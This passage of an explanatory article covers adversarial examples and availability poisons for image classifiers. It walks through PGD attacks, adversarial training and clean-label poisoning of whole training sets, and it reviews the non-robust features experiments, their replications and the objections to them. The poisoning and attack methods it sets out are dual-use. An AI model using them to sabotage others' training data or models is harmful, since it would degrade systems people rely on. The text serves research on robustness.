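# Non-robust features experiments and the origin of adversarial availability poisons

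## What are adversarial examples and availability poisons?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a trained model misclassifies because of a change so slight that a person sees no relevant difference. An availability poison is a change to a training set that lowers the accuracy of any model later trained on it. Two experiments connected these ideas by training models on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained working classifiers on adversarial examples whose labels all looked wrong. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, made a poison from the same kind of images by keeping their correct labels.

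### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier is a function that takes this list, computes a score for every class, and picks the class with the highest score. The function has adjustable parameters, often millions of them, written together as θ. The training program takes a small batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the labels badly. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the opposite direction to lower it. The program repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images, none of them used in training, that it classifies correctly.

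Much of the work on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Random guessing gets 10% accuracy, while a standard model, meaning one trained as just described, gets about 95%.

Restricted ImageNet has larger images and fewer classes than CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues merged 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Of the 203, 118 are kinds of dog. If the test images follow the same proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would be right more than half the time, so a given score means less than it would on CIFAR-10.

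### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples of this kind to the deep learning literature in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give that label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one demonstration, a well-known ImageNet network classified a whole column of altered pictures as ostriches. Random noise has much less effect, even when it is larger, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Networks still correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits when noise made them hardly readable, but none when the digits had adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size.

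Later work mostly fixes a perturbation budget, ε, in advance. The budget is the largest change an attack may make to an image, and it is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most programs divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues use it for most of their poisons. Ilyas and colleagues instead use ℓ2 budgets, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by a little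 over two steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, roughly three and a half times the budget Ilyas and colleagues use on CIFAR-10.

Neither measure models human vision. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that, under ℓ∞, a change to one corner pixel is the same size as an equal change to every pixel in the picture. In practice, the budgets are small enough that people still recognise the original object, which is all most experiments need.

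### Projected gradient descent

An attack changes the image while holding the model's parameters fixed, the reverse of training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an attack that does this in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, then moves every value by the maximum amount allowed in whichever direction raises the loss.

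Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, using the correct label y.
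3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and any that has left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and t for the number of the round:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

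This is the untargeted attack, which pushes the image away from its correct class without specifying which class it should end up in. The targeted attack replaces y with a chosen target class and the plus sign with a minus, so each step lowers the loss for the target. If the target is "cat", an image of a dog moves towards whatever the model scores as "cat". Under an ℓ2 budget, each step has a fixed total length, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation when it exceeds the budget.

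PGD settings vary between papers. Mądry and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (in units of 1/255), Ilyas and colleagues take 100 steps, and Fowl and colleagues take 250. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss has many local maxima. But when Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is fair evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

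### Transfer and adversarial training

An adversarial example made for one model often causes errors in others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and then perturbed the separate test images until the first network misclassified all of them. With the smallest perturbations that achieved this, the second network misclassified 5.9% of the images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of equal size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly 60%, the second network's error rose to 43%, while the error for matching noise was 2.7%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness was very unlikely to be an accident of one training set.

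The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples, and the details of how one does it matter a great deal. In adversarial training, the program attacks the current model afresh at every step, updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then discards those perturbations and makes new ones. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

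where δ is the perturbation and 𝔼 the average over images and labels. The inner part is the attack, the outer part the training. The result is a robust model, though an imperfect one. Their larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after standard training. After adversarial training it had 87.3%, and it still classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

Training once on a fixed set of perturbed images differs from adversarial training. Someone computes the perturbations against an older model, saves the images, and trains a new model on them. Fowl and colleagues note that the new model need only fit those exact images, whereas an adversarially trained model must classify correctly throughout the region around each image. Adversarial training can also fail if the attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack and a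 large perturbation budget, the networks fitted the narrow range of perturbations it produced, did poorly on ordinary images, and had no resistance to PGD.

### Availability poisons

Attacks on training data predate the rise of deep learning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers than deep neural networks, trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. They copied an image of a real digit, gave it the wrong label, adjusted its pixels by following a gradient, and added it to a training set of 100 images. In their examples, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

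*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) distinguishes attacks by the damage they do. An integrity attack lets particular malicious inputs through while the system otherwise works as usual. An availability attack stops the system from working normally, for example by raising its overall error rate. The availability attacks discussed here are also what *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2022) calls "clean-label", meaning that the attacker only perturbs images already in the training set, without adding images or changing labels. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog", so someone checking the data by eye would find nothing wrong.

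Fowl and colleagues describe a contest between a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner can perturb the training images, in the main case all of them, within a budget. The victim then trains a new model from scratch on the result. The poisoner does not know that model's architecture, starting parameters or training routine, so it has to make the perturbations with the gradients of another network, the crafting model, and rely on their working against the victim model too. Its aim is to make the victim model's clean accuracy as low as possible. The poisoner may control the whole training set because it owns the data. A social media company, for instance, could perturb its users' photographs before publishing them, so that they would be useless for training to anyone who scraped them.

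The poisoner's task is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta(\delta), x, y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training, which finds parameters that give a low loss on the perturbed images x_i + δ_i with their labels y_i. In the left-hand part, the poisoner chooses, among all perturbations within the budget, those for which the trained model has the highest loss on clean images. Adversarial training chooses perturbations based on the current parameters, whereas here the poisoner fixes the perturbations first and the victim then fits the parameters to the perturbed images.

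Nobody can solve this problem directly for deep networks. A pixel in a training image affects the final accuracy only through the whole course of training, so a single gradient step on the perturbations would require running training to the end and then tracing each pixel's effect back through every update. Simpler classifiers avoid this because their training problem has an exact solution, and the equations that hold at that solution show how it shifts when a training point moves. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that this method fails for networks because it requires working with a table of second derivatives that has one row and one column for each parameter. For the small digit-reading network in their experiment, which has more than 450,000 parameters, the table would have about 200 billion entries.

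They instead tried an approximation that cuts training short and reconstructs its steps backwards to avoid storing them all. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised that network's error only slightly, but raised a simple linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting. This was a mild test because so few images were poisoned, and the group called for a more thorough one. Still, the result made deep networks look hard to poison. A later survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), treats other poisoning methods as heuristic approaches to the same two-level problem.

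### The position in early 2019

By then, research on attacks against trained models was largely separate from research on attacks against training data, and Fowl and colleagues still describe the literature as divided in 2021. People had seen the resemblance, since Muñoz-González and colleagues call their poisoned images "adversarial training examples". But they obtained these images from the two-level problem and did not train on ordinary adversarial examples.

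Most explanations of adversarial examples attributed them to a flaw. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, which can tilt a classifier's boundary so close to the training data that a small change moves an image across it. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) attributed them to high dimension, proving that, on an artificial task, any model with even a small constant error rate has errors very near most points. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity, because a network that behaves almost like a weighted sum near each image adds up thousands of tiny, well-chosen pixel changes into one large change in output. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues attributed at least part of the problem to too little training data, after showing that robust learning can need far more data than standard learning.

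These accounts can all be partly true, and none had settled the question. They also gave no reason to expect that a model could learn anything useful from the perturbations. If an attack merely exploits a badly placed decision boundary, a new model should learn nothing about cats from a picture of a dog that the attack has pushed towards "cat".

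## Can a classifier learn from images whose labels all look wrong?

Ilyas and colleagues found that it can, and that how well it learns depends on the choice of wrong labels.

### How the training sets are made

The crafting model is a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network (a network that slides small filters across the image). The procedure has six steps.

1. Train the ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the original images and labels.
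2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD to push the image towards t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
4. Save the perturbed image with t as its label and discard the original label.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the saved images, again in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new model on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

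Ilyas and colleagues choose the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they draw each image's target uniformly from all the classes. Pictures of dogs get every label about equally often, so what a person sees in a picture doesn't help predict its label. About one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label by chance.

In the fixed-target set, every label is wrong, because each class's target is the next class in the dataset's numbering. In CIFAR-10, every deer image is altered towards "dog" and labelled "dog". Dogs likewise become "frog", and trucks, the last class, become "airplane", the first.

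The fixed-target set is the harder test because its visible content perfectly predicts the wrong labels. A new model could fit the whole set by learning to recognise animals and vehicles much as people do and giving each one the next class's name. It would then score close to 0% on real test images. With random targets, the visible content doesn't help predict the labels, and a model that learned nothing would score about 10%.

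A model trained on the random-target set could also learn from robust features, and *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one of the main reasons for making the fixed-target set. Suppose some visible feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by only 0.1. No perturbation can change its sign, so it is robust. Under random targets, its average correlation with the new label starts at zero, and the attack raises it to about 0.1. A new model could therefore learn a visible property of cats from the perturbations. Under fixed targets, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack only raises it to −0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates the wrong class.

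### What the new models scored

| Training set | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Restricted ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random-target model scores more than six times chance on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% score is lower but more surprising, because a model that relied on the visible content would have got almost everything wrong.

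Many Restricted ImageNet pictures are of dogs, so the new model could score 87.9% without doing equally well on all nine classes. But the new models cannot have learned to favor "dog" because it was a common training label. Random targets give each of the nine labels to about a ninth of the images. With fixed targets, only pictures from one other class are labeled "dog", and every other class is much rarer than dogs.

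These results imply that at least some of the patterns the attack adds are informative about the target class in photographs that neither model has seen. Engstrom and colleagues point out that if the perturbations only exploited quirks of the crafting model, a new model would learn patterns that mean nothing in real images and would fail on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues call the informative patterns non-robust features, meaning that they are correlated with the true label but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation.

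### The controls

Relabelling and retraining might produce some accuracy even without non-robust features. To check, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both CIFAR-10 sets using a robust model to craft the perturbations. Perturbations of this size usually don't change a robust model's prediction, so they should contain little that a new model could use. Clean accuracy fell to 25.2% for the random-target set and 5.8% for the fixed-target set. The first figure is still well above chance, which is consistent with the loophole that Engstrom and colleagues describe. The second is below chance, as expected if the new model learned from the visible content.

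Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the fixed-target sets relied more on the perturbations or on the visible content. They scored the models on ordinary test images twice, once against the true classes and once against the shifted labels. A model relying on what it learned from the perturbations would label a test picture of a dog "dog", while one relying on the visible content would label it "frog".

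| Crafting model for the fixed-target set | New model gives the true class | New model gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With a standard crafting model, the new model followed the perturbations far more often than the visible content, even though both the perturbations and the visible content predicted the training labels. With a robust crafting model, it followed the visible content more often. The remaining predictions, about 40% with the standard crafting model, matched neither the true class nor the shifted one. So the fixed-target model is a fairly poor classifier, but most of its mistakes do not come from relying on the visible content.

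There are some reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The models' settings come from a grid search that tried all 24 combinations of three learning rates, two batch sizes, and the presence or absence of two common training techniques. The best settings differ between the sets. The search can also inflate the results if settings are chosen by their accuracy on the test images.

Partly for this reason, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the models on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images with the same ten classes. Most models score somewhat worse on it than on the original test set. The fixed-target model scored 44%, no lower than on the original set, and the random-target model scored 55%, about eight points lower. Both did better than the usual relationship between scores on the two sets would predict, so test-set reuse is not a serious explanation.

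The reported accuracies also come from the last step of training. Researchers often keep the version of a model that does best on validation images, but here those images would carry the same strange labels as the training set, so a high score on them would not predict accuracy on real ones. Models trained on robustly crafted sets became less accurate as training went on, so their final scores are below their best, which probably makes the contrast with robust crafting models look a little sharper than it is.

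### Attacks that transfer are easier to learn from

If two models learn the same fragile patterns, adversarial examples for one should fool the other, and the second model should also learn well from a training set made with the first. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five different architectures (network designs) on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary models of each design. The designs that were fooled more often also reached higher clean accuracy after training on the fixed-target set. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second model predicted the target class.

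Five designs is a small sample, and a design might do well on both measures because it resembles a ResNet-50. An experiment that removes the transfer on purpose is more convincing. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained more copies of their crafting model from different random starting parameters. They then changed the attack to push the crafting model towards the target class while keeping the copies' predictions at the original class. The resulting images fooled the crafting model but rarely fooled other models.

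New models trained on these non-transferable images reached 11.3% clean accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% when the same group used the normal attack. Preetum Nakkiran had made a set of this kind in 2019, and Engstrom and colleagues found that it fit the trend line for the five architectures well. So some adversarial examples contain almost nothing a new model can use, and these are the ones that do not transfer. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

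Transfer alone would be weaker evidence, since it has other possible causes. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, and a push along one also moves others. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models came to arrange their concepts in the same way. The paper presents this overlap as a complement to older explanations. It would explain why attacks transfer between models, but the experiments with relabelled training sets also show that a new model can use the perturbations to classify ordinary images.

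### The robust dataset

In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a training set without non-robust features. They use the last internal layer of a robust model, the list of numbers from which it computes the class scores. For each training image x with label y, they pick another training image at random and alter it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values in that layer as x does. They then label the altered image y. They set no perturbation budget, only a limit of 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

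The starting image is unrelated to the label y, so features the robust model doesn't use should be uncorrelated with y. Only the features it uses should remain useful. A new model then trains on this set without adversarial training. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set by the same method from a standard model. All budgets below are ℓ2.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.5 |
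|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Comparison set from a standard model, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gives a model real resistance to attack, though much less than adversarial training does. The resistance does not seem to be an artefact of a weak attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different attack, and neither lowered accuracy by more than about two further points. The images in the comparison set mostly still look like the random pictures they started from, so their labels look wrong too, yet a model trained on them reaches 87.7% accuracy.

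Training on the robust dataset makes a model less dependent on non-robust features but does not seem to get rid of them. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and got a similar clean accuracy, 84.5%. Their model had 42.2% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained model had 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also shifted the outputs of other models trained in the same way, which they take as a sign that the attacks used non-robust features. When they repeated the construction with the new model in place of the robust one, the images looked much more like those made from a standard model. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so ordinary training on the robust dataset can recover the non-robust parts.

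### Repeats on other data and networks

The main result has held up well, though the scores vary. Crawford and colleagues' fixed-target figure is ten points below the original, with the same dataset and architecture. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated the experiment more broadly, using CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). It also added ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change. Its random targets always differ from the true class, so no image keeps a correct label by chance.

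| Clean accuracy by attack type | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2, fixed targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞, random targets | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞, fixed targets | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| ℓ0, random targets | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| ℓ0, fixed targets | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

The random-target model reached 77.1% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 attack, so the few correct labels in the original set were not responsible for its success. The fixed-target results are more mixed. With ℓ0 attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new models scored around 1%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because they learned the visible content and assigned it the shifted labels. Whether the perturbations or the visible content influence a model more depends on the data and the attack, and for simple, bold shapes, a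 few altered pixels are not enough to outweigh the visible content.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to images of pure random noise, which have no visible content to compete with the perturbations. Models trained on these images reached roughly 26% to 33% accuracy on the real MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for what the models learn from it to transfer.

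The paper also contains a proof that helps to explain why random targets are easier. It covers a much simpler case, with two classes labelled +1 and −1, a network with one hidden layer, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another when treated as vectors. The crafting model's decision is then the sign of a function f_old, and the new model's decision for a test image z is the sign of

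$$f_{\text{new}}(z)=\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{f_{\text{old}}(z)}{\left\lVert\sum_n \mu_n y_n x_n\right\rVert}$$

where x_n are the original images, y_n their true labels, t_n their targets, and λ_n and μ_n positive weights. The first term is the effect of the visible images under their new labels. The second is the effect of the perturbations, and it is just the crafting model's own decision function multiplied by a positive number.

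When the targets are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the first term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of images, while the second is of order d/√N. With enough images, the second term dominates, and the new model makes the same prediction as the old one. When every label is reversed, the contributions to the first term no longer cancel, and that term works against the second. Kumano and colleagues must then also assume that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features.

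As N grows, the proof also requires perturbations much smaller than those in common use, so it shows how the effect can arise but doesn't predict the scores of a ResNet-50. A later proof in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the condition on the images and holds for any data distribution, but only for wide two-layer networks.

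Medical images give similar results. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, made random-target sets from five collections of medical scans and microscope images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that common classes cannot inflate the score. All five new models did well above chance. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new model reached 59.2%, against 11% for guessing and 88.6% for a model trained on the original data. The new models did much worse on test images with blur, noise or altered contrast, scoring only slightly above chance in four of the five collections.

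What a new model learns may also depend on how it trains. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. They found that non-robust features were of little use there, while robust features carried over well.

All of these repeats of the relabelling experiment use convolutional networks on images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The Restricted ImageNet result from 2019 used larger images, but only nine broad classes. Mouton and colleagues have not tested higher resolutions or vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, but they expect similar results with both.

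## What is a non-robust feature, and how can a small perturbation carry one?

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, but these extend easily to more classes. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a single number. It might measure how furry a picture looks, or it might be a sum of pixel values that no person would think of computing. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. Otherwise, doubling a function would make it look twice as informative.

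The usefulness of a feature is the average of its product with the label:

$$\text{usefulness}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right]$$

The highest possible value is 1, when f(x) equals y on every image. A feature with a value near 0 is useless, and one with a negative value becomes useful when its sign is reversed. Usefulness under attack is the same average after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ for each image:

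$$\text{usefulness under attack}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\,\right]$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach or approach within the budget ε. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero on ordinary images but below zero under attack.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training measures the loss after the attack, so giving weight to a feature that the attacker can reverse raises that loss.

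### An example with two coordinates

Suppose each "image" has only two numbers, u and v, and its label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. u equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise, while v is always 0.05y. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1).

The number u already has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an attack lowers this by 0.1, to 0.7. To standardise v, we multiply it by 20, after which it always equals y and has a usefulness of 1. But this also multiplies the attacker's 0.1 by 20, so an attack lowers the usefulness by 2, to −1. By the definitions, u is robust and v is useful but non-robust.

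A model that predicts from the sign of v classifies every clean point correctly and every attacked point wrongly. One that predicts from the sign of u is right on 90% of points in both cases. v is the better choice if only clean accuracy matters.

A perturbation of 0.1 is small compared with the distance between the classes along u, which is 2. Along v the classes are only 0.1 apart, so the same perturbation can move a point from one class's value to the other's. A small perturbation can therefore carry a whole feature if the classes differ in that feature by a small but very consistent amount.

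Suppose we now push every point towards the opposite class and give it the opposite label, as in the fixed-target set. A point at (1, 0.05) with label +1 moves to (0.9, −0.05) and gets the label −1. Its v is now exactly what an ordinary point of class −1 would have, but its u still looks like class +1.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on the original data | 0.8 | 1 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.7 | −1 |
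| Average product with the new label after relabelling | −0.7 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy of a model that learns from it on the original data | 90% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy of a model that learns from it on the relabelled data | 10% | 100% |

A model that learns from u on the relabelled data predicts class −1 when u is positive, so it misclassifies 90% of clean points. A model that learns from v classifies every clean point correctly, even though most of the training labels would look wrong to a person who could see only u.

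Whether a model learns u or v depends on how it is trained. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero weights learns u first, because larger inputs produce larger gradients. But only v fits every training point, so with a standard loss and enough training, the classifier eventually relies mainly on v. Real networks can also learn either one, as the mixed fixed-target results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show.

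### What the definitions predict for the relabelled sets

For the random-target set, Ilyas and colleagues want the average product of a feature and the new label to be positive for useful non-robust features and close to zero for all others. For the fixed-target set, the average product should again be positive for useful non-robust features, but negative for robust features because they still indicate the original class. It can take any value for features that were useless on the original data, since learning them does not help on clean test images.

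If the fixed-target set has these properties, a model trained on it can beat chance on clean images only by using non-robust features. The models trained on it did beat chance.

The sets only approximate these conditions. Nobody has a list of all the features in CIFAR-10, so the method uses a trained model in their place.

### What makes a linear feature fragile

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for non-robust features in the simplest place, among weighted sums of pixel values. Let w be the list of weights and σ the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, with the pixel values shifted to have an average of zero. The standardised feature is then f(x) = w·x/σ, and its usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

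$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_*}{\sigma}$$

The split works because a given perturbation changes a weighted sum by the same amount for every image, so the largest shift an attacker can cause is also the same for every image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights, and under an ℓ2 budget it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For v in the example, the weight is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the largest shift is 0.1 × 1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations, as before. A linear feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the feature varies in real data.

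Goh then plotted usefulness against robustness for features that tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, a set of uncorrelated patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Patterns of fine detail were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single pattern was both highly useful and non-robust, but there were two ways to construct such a feature from these patterns.

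One way to get a useful non-robust feature is to add up many weak, fragile patterns. Suppose 100 uncorrelated patterns each have a usefulness of 0.05, equal standard deviations, and perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. Their sum has a usefulness of 100 × 0.05/√100 = 0.5, ten times that of each pattern. It is no less fragile under an ℓ2 budget, because the ratio of its weight vector's length to its standard deviation is the same as for each pattern alone. Goh considers this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

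The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. We can add a third number r to the example, set to +0.03 or −0.03 at random, independently of the label. The feature u + 25r has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a usefulness of 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. An attack lowers its usefulness by 0.1 × 26/1.25 = 2.08, to −1.44. By the definition, this feature is useful and non-robust, although all its information about the label comes from the robust number u.

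### Objections to the definition

Goh thinks the mixed feature exposes a flaw in the definition. A model that relied on u + 25r would be easy to attack, but the attack would work mainly by changing r, which has nothing to do with either class. The mixed feature is therefore much closer to a bug than to a feature, yet it falls in the same category as v under the definition.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows the mixture, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. The three-number example shows why. If the crafting model relies on u + 25r, the attack moves both u and r by 0.1 towards the new label. Since r was originally only ±0.03, its sign now always matches the new label, and a new model can fit the training set perfectly using r. On clean points r is random again, so that model scores 50%, which is chance. A new model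 that uses u instead scores 10%. Neither model beats chance, but the networks in the actual experiment did.

This reply shows that mixtures cannot explain all of the vulnerability, because at least some of the perturbations must be informative about the new class. It doesn't rule out mixtures in standard models, and some of those models' vulnerability may well come from them. Goh agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that no definition yet separates the two constructions.

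Nakkiran (2019) makes a more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calling the definition vacuous. Every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense, because every robust feature has a non-robust twin with the same value on all real data. For example, the feature u is always exactly +1 or −1 in the clean data, and its twin can be defined to equal u at those two values and −u everywhere else. On clean data, the twin is as useful as u, at 0.8. But the slightest perturbation reverses it, and its usefulness under attack is about −1.1.

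The definition covers every possible function of the image, including this twin, which no one expects a neural network to learn. Any dataset with robust features therefore also has useful, non-robust ones, so we learn nothing about a dataset's structure from the fact that it contains them. Ilyas and colleagues did not answer this point in their reply to Nakkiran.

The objection is right about the definition, but it weakens the experiment less. To benefit from the relabelled images, a new model has to learn the same fragile patterns as the crafting model, and those patterns have to work on real test images. Networks of five different designs did this to varying degrees. It is therefore more defensible to define a "non-robust feature" as a fragile pattern that ordinary networks tend to learn from the data and that helps them classify new images. This definition depends on the kind of model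 as well as the data, as Nakkiran also concludes about the original definition.

Nakkiran also gives an example of fragility without any such pattern. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Pixel values are −1 for black and +1 for white, with random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image.

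The network had to change its output steeply between nearby images to fit the wrong labels, and this made it vulnerable. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. So a model's vulnerability does not prove that its training data contain useful, non-robust features. Evidence for them has to come from what new models can learn from the perturbations.

### Why ordinary training picks up fragile features

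Ilyas and colleagues analyse a task in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same shape and opposite centres. The best classifier weights each direction according to the distance between the centres and the spread of the data. If the coordinates are independent, each one's weight is its class average divided by its variance.

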